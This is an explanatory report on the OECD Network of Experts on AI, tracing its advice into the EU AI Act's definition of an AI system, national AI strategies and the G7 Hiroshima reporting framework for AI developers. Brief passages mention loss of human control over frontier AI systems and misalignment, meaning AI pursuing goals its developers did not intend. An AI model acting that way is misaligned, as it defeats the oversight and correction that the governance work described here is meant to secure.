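# The OECD Network of Experts on AI: its influence on AI governance and how that influence is judged

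## What the network is and how its advice reaches governments

The OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI) is an informal network of unpaid specialists who advise the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on artificial intelligence policy. Its members come from ministries, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society organisations, and they work in groups that each cover one subject, such as AI incidents or computing capacity. The network first met in early 2020. OECD staff turn its discussions into draft reports, which governments approve, change or shelve, and the network itself takes no decisions on the OECD's behalf. In July 2024 the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative, merged with the OECD's AI work, and the network has since been part of a larger expert community under GPAI.

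The OECD is an organisation of 38 member countries that compiles economic data, analyses policy and agrees common standards. Its governing Council can adopt a Decision, which binds every member that did not abstain, or a Recommendation, which is not legally binding. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment in its guide to its legal instruments, and expects the governments that subscribe, called Adherents, to do their best to carry it out.

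Such texts are usually called soft law, meaning agreed rules or standards that carry no legal penalty for breach. Most of the network's work relates to one of them, the Council's 2019 Recommendation on AI. It contains the ten OECD AI Principles: five on values, such as transparency and accountability, and five on what governments should do, such as investing in research and preparing workers for change. An Adherent that disregards a principle can expect, at most, an unfavourable mention in a progress report, because the Council also told its digital policy committee to monitor how governments implement the Recommendation.

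### From one expert group to a merged community

In May 2018 that committee, now the Digital Policy Committee, agreed to form an expert group to outline principles for AI. Over 50 people joined, according to the OECD's (2024) background notes to the Recommendation. Some of them were government officials. The chair, Wonki Min, was a Korean vice-minister who also chaired the parent committee, according to the OECD's list of participants, and Australia sent two officials from its industry department.

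The group finished in February 2019. The committee then drafted a Recommendation from the group's final paper, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. Ministers adopted it in Council on 22 May. The *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2024), prepared for ministers five years later, gives this sequence. Governments decided on the standard using material from the experts, and some of the same people took part in both stages.

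The committee repeated the arrangement in July 2019, when it agreed to create ONE AI. It renewed the network's mandate every year up to 2024, according to the OECD's (2024) *Terms of reference* for participants. One of the early groups studied national AI policies. It ran from February 2020 to March 2022 and, according to the OECD's page on the subject, published a report in June 2021 on how countries were putting the Principles into practice. The committee then turned this group into an official body, the Working Party on AI Governance, whose members are mostly the national officials responsible for AI policy. The OECD abbreviates the Working Party to AIGO, the same abbreviation it had used for the 2018-19 expert group, so readers need to check the date to know which body a source means.

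GPAI started in June 2020 with fifteen founding members and soon ran into trouble. Canada and France had promoted it as an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw its working groups. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a commentary on the lessons of GPAI, blames the trouble on an unstable budget and a structure that made other members feel Canada and France were in control. The deeper problem was a disagreement about purpose. Experts joined believing they would recommend policy. Governments, including the United States and some large European countries, insisted that officials with formal mandates should make policy at places like the OECD, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The same commentary credits the OECD, with technical input from ONE AI, with filling the gap by producing a definition of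 AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a line of work on AI incidents.

GPAI's members had to decide its future because the agreement under which the OECD hosted its secretariat expired in December 2023. Talks on a replacement failed, and members extended the old terms by six months. A GPAI concept note (2024) describes their choice between a secretariat outside the OECD and a full merger. They chose the merger in March 2024, and India, which then held the chair, announced it at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July. The merged body kept the GPAI name. It began with 44 member countries and, by the OECD's count, reached 46 in February 2026 with the addition of Malta and Saudi Arabia. The European Union also takes part.

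The network's current name is unclear. Under the concept note, ONE AI and GPAI's own expert body merged into a single "expert community". The website menu around the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a blog post of December 2026, uses the label "Community of Experts", but in mid-2026 the page it linked to still described an "OECD.AI Network of Experts" advising the Working Party. Individual groups have kept their titles for longer. The OECD (2025) headed its summary of a March 2025 meeting "OECD Expert Group on AI Futures", the same title the group had before the merger.

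### Who advises, and on what terms

In April 2024 the OECD counted over 400 experts in six groups, covering risk and accountability; AI incidents; compute and climate; AI futures; an index of countries' progress on trustworthy AI; and AI, data and privacy. The last three groups were about a year old or younger. GPAI brought four more groups to the merger, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. All four subjects still have their own pages on the OECD's AI website, alongside newer ones such as AI and health. OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* puts the combined community at over 500 specialists. That figure includes GPAI's experts, so comparing it with the 2024 total doesn't show how much the OECD's original network grew.

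Under the July 2024 terms of reference, each OECD member country may nominate up to two members per group, and so may each of four recognised stakeholder bodies, which represent business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community. A group's co-chairs decide whether to invite each nominee. They and the Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, can also invite other people to fill a gap in expertise or balance the membership. The Secretariat selects the co-chairs after consulting member countries. Appointments last a year, and renewal depends partly on attendance.

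Experts are supposed to use their own judgement, whatever the interests of the body that nominated them. This is difficult for serving officials, and the network includes many of them. Governments can therefore help write the advice they later receive. In November 2024, for example, the three co-chairs of the AI Futures group were the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein, who ran digital policy at the German Federal Chancellery (OECD, 2025).

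Members are unpaid, and the OECD does not normally cover their travel. Groups meet by video for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, or roughly ten to thirteen hours a year. Members exchange documents and comments online between meetings. This schedule leaves too little time for a group to write a long report, and the terms of reference leave the drafting to the Secretariat.

A group's co-chairs aim for full consensus, which means that no one objects to a text in the last meetings or through official channels. They can also accept rough consensus, in which a "broad majority" agrees and only a minority disagrees. The OECD sets the minimum for a broad majority at 50% plus one, so in a group of sixty, 31 members could approve a text that the other 29 opposed.

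### The route of a piece of advice

Suppose the group on AI incidents wants the OECD to publish guidance on reporting them. The co-chairs and the Secretariat put the subject on the agenda, and members comment in meetings and online. One member's objection can prevent full consensus but cannot stop the text, because rough consensus is enough. If the group does not reach even rough consensus, the Secretariat may use the discussion in a report but must describe the disagreement neutrally.

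The Secretariat then writes the draft, which should accurately reflect the group's "deliberations and choices". But the staff choose the words, order and emphasis, which gives them a good deal of influence, probably more than any single expert has.

The draft then goes to the Working Party and, if it needs formal approval, to the Digital Policy Committee above it. Government representatives make the decisions there, and they can ask for changes or withhold approval. Co-chairs may attend to present the group's work or advise, and the stakeholder bodies join the discussion. Many texts go no higher. For example, the committee approved the OECD's 2021 and 2023 reviews of how countries were implementing the Principles. In December 2023, on a proposal from the Working Party, it also approved a memorandum explaining the OECD's new definition of an AI system.

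A change to the Recommendation itself has to go to the OECD Council, which is made up of ambassadors from the member countries and a representative of the European Commission. Under the OECD's founding convention, the Council acts by mutual agreement. A member that dislikes a text can abstain and let the others go ahead, or object and block it for everyone. This rule is stricter than in the expert groups, where a minority can be overruled.

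The merger added a second route, for reports, guidance and frameworks that carry the GPAI name. The Secretariat prepares an outline with the experts. A Steering Group of interested governments, stakeholders and expert co-chairs comments on the outline, as does the Plenary, where all GPAI members sit as equals. The Secretariat then writes the full document and submits it to the Plenary, which approves it by consensus. India and Senegal, which have no seat on the OECD Council, can therefore hold up a GPAI report, though not an amendment to the Recommendation. Expert co-chairs attend the Plenary as observers, so they can argue about a document but cannot block its approval.

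The Plenary meets about twice a year, so a paper that waits for a session at both the outline and the final stage will spend around six months between them, unless members agree to use a written procedure. Experts who want to move faster can publish under a separate, affiliated label, outside the agreed programme and without its funding, once member governments have had three weeks to comment. The centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo can support such projects, and the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* describes a lab for exploratory work and an incubator for scaling up promising initiatives.

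### What would count as influence

Because each text has many contributors, claims that the network changed a law or policy should be treated carefully. The evidence for these claims falls into three levels of strength.

The weakest evidence of the network's influence is that a law or strategy resembles something the network worked on. The OECD found in 2024 that most national AI strategies shared themes with the Principles, such as inclusive growth, research funding and skills. But a national AI strategy would probably promise money for research even without the Principles. The governments that agreed the Principles also wrote the strategies, so either could have influenced the other, or both could have drawn on ideas that were common at the time.

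Citation is better evidence of influence because it shows that the drafters knew the work and found a use for it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, used the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems in its AI Risk Management Framework. The OECD had developed that scheme through ONE AI, with a public consultation. This doesn't show whether the US guidance would have been different without the scheme.

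The strongest evidence of influence would show that a decision would have been different without the network. This could include successive drafts that changed after the advice arrived, or testimony from the negotiators. Even then, the decisive idea might have come from the staff who drafted the text or a government delegate rather than from the experts.

For its 2024 report, the OECD surveyed Adherents about the Principles by sending a questionnaire to Working Party delegates, so the answers came from the same officials who oversee its AI work. At least some questions drew few replies. The chart of opportunities from advanced AI is based on seventeen replies and the chart of risks on seven, although 46 countries had adhered to the Principles at the time.

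### Where opinion divides

Most Adherents nevertheless told the OECD that the Principles gave them a solid foundation for national policy and helped to align their approaches with those of other countries. Ministers have also welcomed the merger. In a statement, the Singaporean and Korean co-chairs of GPAI's ministerial council recorded ministers' praise for the "important bridges between research and AI policy development" that GPAI had built (GPAI, 2026), though these ministers were assessing their own partnership.

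Some of the doubts come from the same governments. Several Adherents said that the Principles may not be enough without regulation to back them up. Others found such general statements difficult to turn into practical measures. The lack of any penalty is also an issue for the Hiroshima reporting framework, an OECD-run questionnaire in which AI developers voluntarily describe how they manage risk. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the civil society network OECD Watch called the OECD's advice to companies useful but complained that it "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI".

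Critics also object to the pace. Governments introduced a new definition of an AI system in November 2023 but did not otherwise revise the Principles until May 2024, five years after adopting them and about a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT. Some also think the OECD's work gives too little attention to frontier risks, the severe harms that could come from the most capable AI systems, including loss of human control over them. One Adherent asked for more work on whether the Principles are effective against such risks. *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (DeMello, 2024) reports that when the experts in the AI Futures group met in November 2024, some raised the loss of human control, but most were hesitant to make it a near-term priority. The account relies on a colleague who attended the meeting and had advised the OECD since 2018.

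## Did its work shape the EU AI Act and national policies?

The best evidence that the OECD has changed a law is the definition of an AI system in the European Union's AI Act. The Act, a binding regulation in force since August 2024, uses almost the same definition that the OECD Council adopted on 8 November 2023, a month before EU negotiators agreed on the Act's terms. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the Act covers only systems that fit the definition, apart from separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The wording therefore helps determine which products are subject to the Act's bans, duties and fines.

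| Clause | OECD, May 2019 | OECD, November 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | machine-based system | machine-based system | machine-based system |
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | as OECD 2023 |
| Inference | no clause | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | as OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus content | as OECD 2023 |
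| Environment | real or virtual | physical or virtual | as OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | as OECD 2019 |
| Adaptiveness | no clause | systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

### What each change lets in or leaves out

The phrase "human-defined objectives" didn't fit chatbots well, because nobody writes down a chatbot's objectives. The chatbot acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly through training on human feedback. In a blog post explaining the revision, the OECD gave ChatGPT as an example of a system with implicit objectives, along with self-driving systems that follow traffic rules but have no stated aim of protecting lives. The new wording clearly covers both, as well as everything the old wording covered.

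The word "infers" narrows the definition. Read literally, the 2019 text could cover a spreadsheet that forecasts sales, because it defined a system only by what it produced and for what purpose. The 2023 text adds a condition about how the system produces its output. According to the OECD, a system infers when it processes an input through one or more models, as an image classifier does with pixels. This condition is still easy to meet, and the European Commission later set a stricter one.

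Adding "content" to the definition looks like the main response to generative AI, but it probably changed the scope very little. The OECD regards text, images and video as technically a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions, so the old definition arguably covered generative systems already, and the new word makes that clear. The OECD also replaced "real" with "physical", partly because virtual environments are real too.

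The OECD had just dropped the phrase "operate with varying levels" of autonomy, worried that it might suggest a single system whose autonomy rises and falls. The EU kept the phrase and placed it in the definition itself. The Commission treats some independence from human control as a necessary condition, so the Act does not cover a tool that people operate entirely by hand. Adaptiveness is optional, so a model that stops learning before its release can qualify, as can a recommender system that keeps adjusting to its users.

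### Who borrowed from whom

The Commission's original proposal, of April 2021, defined an AI system differently, as software developed with techniques listed in an annex, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law. The proposal did share the OECD's phrase about human-defined objectives. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and a broad group that included statistical approaches and search and optimisation. That list could have brought a lot of ordinary statistics under the Act. But the word "software" was arguably too narrow, because it might miss AI built purely in hardware, according to a comment in a working paper of the Council of the European Union.

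EU governments narrowed the definition in two steps while negotiating in the Council of the European Union, which is separate from the OECD Council. To exclude traditional software, a compromise text (Council of the European Union, 2021) required a system to work out how to reach its objectives "by learning, reasoning or modelling". The governments' agreed position of December 2022 limited the techniques to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. It also used the verb "infers", as WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) records.

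The European Parliament moved towards the OECD's definition of AI. Inside Privacy's *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act* quotes a draft of 3 March 2023 that already included "machine-based system", "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". Several political groups and industry organisations had asked for alignment with the OECD, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote*. The resulting definition was broader than the governments' version, as the law firm Bird & Bird noted that May in *AI Act moves to plenary vote in European Parliament*.

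These dates suggest that the OECD and the EU borrowed from each other, whereas the usual account is that the OECD wrote a definition and the EU adopted it. "Content" was in the Commission's proposal two and a half years before the OECD added it. "Infers" appeared in an EU text eleven months before the OECD adopted it, and "explicit or implicit objectives" eight months before. Other terms went from the OECD to the EU. "Machine-based" and "varying levels of autonomy" come from the OECD's 2019 text. The clause on adaptiveness was in neither the Commission's proposal nor Parliament's draft, and it appeared in the OECD's revision before the final Act.

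The order of publication does not establish who thought of a phrase first, because many of the same governments were negotiating both texts. Of the OECD's 38 members, 22 belong to the EU, and the Commission takes part in OECD work. Parliament's drafters could have seen OECD working papers, and any of those 22 governments could have blocked an OECD definition it disliked. The EU's timetable also seems to have determined the OECD's. In a blog post, the OECD described the revision as a timely chance to align with rules under way in the EU and Japan, and said member countries had agreed to pursue it "urgently", ahead of their wider review of the Principles.

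There is good evidence that influence also ran from the OECD to the EU. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note from the presidency to member states' ambassadors, says negotiators changed Article 3(1) to bring it closer to the work of international organisations, "notably the OECD". *Recital 12* (Future of Life Institute), one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, calls for close alignment with international organisations to provide legal certainty and to encourage convergence and wide acceptance.

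The negotiators' explanation is strong evidence that the OECD text affected the Act's wording. The text probably helped them to compromise, since it combined the governments' "infers" with Parliament's "explicit or implicit objectives", and the United States and Japan had already agreed to it. Without it, the Act would probably still have covered machine learning and chatbots, in somewhat different words.

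The network's share of the credit is much harder to establish. An earlier expert group and the committee that followed it produced the 2019 wording before the network existed. In its account of the 2023 revision, the OECD attributes the decision to member countries and cites "scientific consensus" on objectives, but it doesn't attribute any clause to the network's experts. They may well have supplied some of the technical reasoning, but the published record supports a claim of influence only for the OECD and its member governments.

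### The same words, read differently

The EU and the OECD may interpret their shared definition differently. The Commission approved draft guidelines on the definition on 6 February 2025 and formally issued them on 29 July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission cites the OECD's explanatory memorandum for the distinction between a system's building phase and its use phase, but sets its own limits on what "infers" covers.

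For the European Commission, inference depends largely on how a system was built: developers must have used machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based techniques. The Commission excludes a traditional chess program that scores positions by fixed rules, and a forecast that simply repeats last week's average temperature. It even excludes some systems that use machine learning, such as models that approximate cloud physics to speed up weather simulations, or that predict network traffic so that a satellite can allocate bandwidth.

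The Commission accepts that systems of this kind can infer, but argues that they do not go beyond "basic data processing". It suggests that many years of established use are one sign that a method belongs in this category. Age is an odd test for a definition that is supposed to keep up with technology. Under the OECD's simpler account, a model that estimates cloud behaviour from atmospheric data is inferring. The OECD's reading of the same words therefore seems to cover more systems than the Commission's.

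The EU's reading also comes partly from its own drafts. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, continuing the effort governments began in 2021 to keep out traditional software. It also names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, so the techniques in the governments' 2022 position remain in the recital, though not in the article itself.

The OECD's wording helps determine which systems the Act covers, but EU lawmakers decided what developers must do. According to the Commission, most AI systems that meet the definition face no requirements under the Act. The heavier duties depend on the EU's risk categories, and the largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, apply to banned practices. General-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, have separate rules.

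The first major revision of the Act, the Digital Omnibus, also left the definition of an AI system unchanged. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties and added new bans. In Article 3, it changed the meaning of "safety component" and added definitions for smaller companies, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Borrowings outside the EU

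The network has a stronger claim to credit for the *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022), which describes a system under five headings: people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and task and output. The framework is meant to help officials judge risk in context. For example, a translation tool and a tool for detecting disease might use similar models, but their mistakes have very different consequences.

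Besides using the framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked with a simpler description of an AI system's lifecycle than the one in the Recommendation, as did the OECD. In 2024 the OECD proposed changing the Recommendation to match. The OECD reports that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, used the proposed lifecycle definition and the 2023 definition of an AI system in its convention on AI, which binds the countries that join it. The OECD also reports that the classification framework featured in the EU institutions' work on the AI Act, but does not identify any provision that the framework changed.

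National governments have drawn mainly on the Principles, which predate the network. The OECD reports that Italy, Korea and Türkiye built them into their AI strategies, and that Korea also used them in its ethical standards. Israel used them for a draft policy on regulation and ethics, and Japan referred to them in government discussions and draft guidelines for business. These descriptions rely largely on what governments told the OECD, and governments have little reason to report that they ignored its advice.

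The UK's white paper of March 2023, *AI regulation: a pro-innovation approach*, asked existing regulators to apply five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The first four closely match parts of the OECD Principles. The fifth expands on the OECD's point, made under transparency, that people harmed by an AI system's output should be able to challenge it. The UK left out the OECD's opening principle, on inclusive growth and sustainable development.

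The UK did not adopt the OECD's definition of AI either. The white paper identified AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy. Eight months later the OECD, of which the UK is a member, added adaptiveness to its own definition. That could be a coincidence, but national policy also feeds into OECD texts. The white paper is good evidence that British officials used the Principles, and it also shows that they selected freely from them.

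The Principles also left governments free to choose very different kinds of regulation. The EU wrote a binding law for all sectors, and Canada and Brazil proposed laws. The UK and Israel preferred non-binding principles for regulators to apply in each sector. The US relied heavily on guidance and an executive order. Canada and the US still subscribed to the Principles in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order and Canada's bill lapsed because its Parliament was prorogued.

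### What the OECD's count of policies can show

The OECD made its broadest case for national uptake in its April 2024 report to ministers. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but by early 2024, 41 Adherents had one and three more were preparing one. The OECD's policy database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, including 850 reported by the 46 Adherents and the EU.

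Twice a year, the OECD invites national contact points to enter their countries' policies in a structured survey, with details such as budgets and target groups. The OECD then matches the policies to the Principles. This makes a useful directory, but a match shows only that a policy resembles a Principle, which is the weakest evidence of influence. For example, a country that funds AI research appears to be implementing Principle 2.1 whether or not its officials have read it.

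Some of the OECD's examples predate the 2019 Principles, so they cannot be effects of them. Under transparency, the OECD lists a 2016 French law on algorithms used by government, and under research, a French programme that began in 2018. Such examples show that the Principles described policies governments already favoured, which may help explain why so many governments could agree to them.

The totals are also difficult to interpret. Adherents reported about 290 initiatives on research, 400 on the digital ecosystem and over 200 on skills. These figures add up to more than the total of 850, so some initiatives must count towards several principles. Adherents reported roughly 18 initiatives each, while other jurisdictions reported about seven each. But Adherents include most of the world's richest countries, which would probably have more AI policies anyway.

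The OECD concluded that "evidence indicates progress" on all ten Principles, although it wanted more work on monitoring AI's effects on jobs. Because every principle received the same verdict, it is hard to tell which ones changed anything. The OECD did not compare countries before and after they subscribed, or identify drafts that officials revised after consulting the Principles, and either would be more informative.

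### Turning principles into practice

Some Adherents had difficulty applying the Principles, which they blamed on the Principles' generality and on a lack of technical knowledge or of money for policy work and investment. They asked the OECD for detailed guidelines, training for officials, help with drafting policy, and technical standards. These requests suggest that the Principles gave some governments a starting point, but that those governments did not know what to do next.

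The OECD already had an online catalogue of more than 700 tools for making AI trustworthy, 34 of them specifically for generative AI. In May 2024 ministers instructed the OECD's digital policy committee to develop further practical guidance. The OECD quotes this instruction in its later due diligence guidance for companies. An AI Policy Toolkit for governments followed, with policy examples from different countries. A June 2026 post listed on the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page describes the toolkit as a way to put the Principles into practice.

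The network contributed more directly to the OECD.AI Index, which compares how far countries have put the Recommendation into practice. One of its expert groups, formed in September 2023, provided the basis for the index. OECD staff prepared the technical paper, and the Working Party and the Digital Policy Committee discussed successive versions. The OECD (2026) published the index in February 2026, with 28 indicators covering the five recommendations to governments. According to a summary by NRAT (2026), Ukraine's repository of academic texts, the results for 2023 and 2024 differed widely between countries.

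The Index improves on counting initiatives because its common indicators make it harder for a government to look good simply by reporting more policies. It doesn't directly assess the five values-based Principles, such as fairness and accountability. Its results begin in 2023, so it has no baseline from before the Principles and cannot show what changed because of them.

Other comparisons give reason to doubt that a government's strategy is a good guide to what it does. The Center for Data Innovation's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026*, which examines how public servants use AI, finds uneven progress in turning government plans into everyday practice. Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation* reports that the OECD found a similar pattern in its wider work on digital government, with countries tending to be better at setting strategy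 than at implementing and monitoring it.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, comes closer to judging national AI rules from outside. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* rates countries' policies and practices on twelve metrics. Two of the metrics are whether a country has endorsed the OECD Principles and whether it is implementing them. A country can therefore gain points just for endorsing the Principles, which makes the overall score a poor test of whether they improved its policies.

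## Does voluntary reporting change what companies do?

There is little evidence so far that voluntary reporting changes what companies do. The best test is the Hiroshima reporting framework, the OECD's voluntary questionnaire on managing AI risks. Some participants have found that answering the questions helped them organise their policies. But the main outside study of the reports identifies no company that tested a model differently, delayed a release or added a safeguard because of the framework.

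### From a G7 code to an OECD questionnaire

The G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, as generative AI spread quickly. By the end of that year they had agreed the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a voluntary list of 11 actions for organisations developing advanced AI. The actions include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly on AI systems and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The Code had no system for monitoring whether companies followed it. G7 ministers promised one in their Trento Declaration of March 2024, and their working group on digital policy asked the OECD to develop it.

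The Italian G7 presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) reports that the working group oversaw a draft of the framework, with support from the OECD and comments from experts in business, universities, civil society and research institutes. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested the draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024. The finished framework opened on 7 February 2025.

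ONE AI's part in this is hard to find. Neither the Italian summary nor the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* mentions the network. The OECD lists a task force of 17 organisations that informed the framework. All but three are companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) also describes the OECD as "informed by leading AI developers". For the 2026 revision, the OECD credits unnamed "individual experts", who may have included members of the network. On this evidence, though, credit for the framework belongs to the G7 governments that asked for it, the OECD staff who presented the draft, and the companies that helped shape questions they would later answer.

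The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven sections, on identifying risks, managing risks and security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling AI content, safety research, and wider social benefits. Most called for written answers. It asks, for example, how an organisation tests a system before moving it beyond development, and whether the organisation has a programme for detecting insider threats.

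Participants must answer every question and confirm that their answers are accurate, and the OECD publishes them in full. Its staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Participants appear on the OECD's website under a Hiroshima brand, which is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code. The OECD can remove an organisation that misses its annual report, gives inaccurate information or acts contrary to what it reported. Because the staff do not check whether answers are true, this sanction depends largely on somebody else noticing the problem.

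### Who has reported

Accounts of the first round give its size as 19, 20, 24 or 25 reports, depending on when the writer counted. The OECD list of publication dates shows 19 by late April 2025, 20 by the end of May, 24 by 18 November and 25 by 29 December. Version 2.0, launched in May 2026, had received 31 reports by 2 October and 35 by 19 November.

At the launch of version 2.0, the OECD (2026) published a list of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it. The table compares that list with what seven large developers had done by late November 2026. All seven belonged to the task force, Amazon through its cloud computing arm.

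| Developer | Report in 2025 | On the May 2026 pledge list | Version 2.0 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes, 30 pages | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | yes, 60 pages | yes | yes |
| Anthropic | yes, 10 pages | no | yes |
| Google | yes, 28 pages | unconfirmed | probably |
| Amazon | yes, 23 pages | yes | not yet |
| Mistral AI | no | yes | not yet |
| Meta | no | no | no |

A pledge to report is at best a rough guide to whether an organisation will do so. Anthropic reported without being on the list of pledges, while only about 20 of the organisations on it had reported six months later. The others may still report, because the OECD will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis. Amazon has been late before. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* names it among the companies that had pledged to join the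 first round, but its report appeared six months after the April 2025 deadline.

Keeping participants may be harder than recruiting them. Nine of the 25 first-round organisations, including Amazon and SoftBank, had apparently not filed again by late November, although the rules require a report at least every twelve months. Ten of the 35 version 2.0 reports come from French organisations, which filed none in the first round. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, so encouragement from its government may explain some of the growth.

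### What the first reports told outsiders

In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. The OECD summary describes a wide range of methods for identifying risks, with organisations combining quantitative measures and expert judgement. The analysis mainly describes what the companies wrote.

A more thorough study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, came from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed designers of the framework, civil society representatives and people at large AI companies. They also sought out organisations that had not reported. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers can't represent the AI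 industry as a whole. Researchers were the largest group, and about half of all respondents knew of the framework but not in detail.

The reports were difficult to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and Anthropic's was four pages shorter than the one from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as users of it in their own products or services. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. A customer choosing between two suppliers might therefore find that one describes a specific model and the other its general policies.

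Companies' claims were also hard to check. Companies described red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. These missing results help explain how the OECD's analysis could find quantitative methods in use while Bogen and colleagues found few numbers. Most companies also did not clearly separate measures already in place from plans or trials.

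The reports lacked detail partly because many questions in the questionnaire asked whether an organisation did something without asking how, and partly because of choices companies made. About a third of the reports relied extensively on links to other documents, which can change or disappear. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller organisations and pointed readers to their own published policies, although they had ample staff to write a detailed answer.

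Of the 17 organisations in the task force that helped develop the framework, fewer than half had reported when Bogen and colleagues counted. The incentives to report were probably weak if even organisations that understood the questions and had a say in them often did not answer.

The appendix to Bogen and colleagues' study shows that the survey rightly asked participating organisations whether reporting had encouraged changes to their internal policies, but the published findings do not include a count of the answers. The study has ties to companies it examined. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time of publication. These ties are more likely to have softened the study's criticism than strengthened it. Bogen and colleagues still regard the framework as valuable and want governments to improve it.

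Foundation models, the large general models behind products such as chatbots, became less transparent in 2025, the framework's first year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. They had become more transparent the year before. This is weak evidence against the framework, since companies might have disclosed even less without it.

### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD redesigned the questionnaire with smaller organisations in mind and tested it in seven countries. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, so analysts can count how many organisations report a practice and read how each one applies it. Model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI each get questions suited to their role. New questions cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

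These changes address part of the criticism. Bogen and colleagues had recommended mixing structured and open questions and giving clearer guidance for different kinds of organisation. Participants had made similar complaints directly to the OECD, so the study may not have prompted the redesign.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consider version 2.0 an improvement but object that it leaves out the most useful information. It has no questions about which AI risks an organisation faces or which of its safeguards address each risk. A company could therefore complete the report without naming any of its risks. For example, it could describe regular red teaming and an incident team without disclosing that it worries about criminals using its model for cyberattacks, or explaining how either measure would help.

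When companies choose which AI risks to discuss, they tend to write about some much more than others. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies, including any Hiroshima reports. Among the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged no AI risks. Of the companies developing general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample includes only publicly listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. The study also covers only what companies publish, and some may manage risks they do not discuss.

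The OECD has started to analyse the new reports in a series of blog posts. *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November 2026, introduces the 31 reports submitted between June and September. *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, finds that 26 of the organisations that submitted them build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 explain how they include agents in risk management over a system's lifetime.

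Only eight of the 26 describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. The finding is useful because a model that can delete files or send payments poses risks that it would not pose in a chat window. The mostly open answers in the first questionnaire would have made this gap harder to count. However, the figures are self-reported. Some of the other 18 may assess the whole system without mentioning it, and the eight may have started doing so long before they saw the questionnaire.

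### The case for reporting anyway

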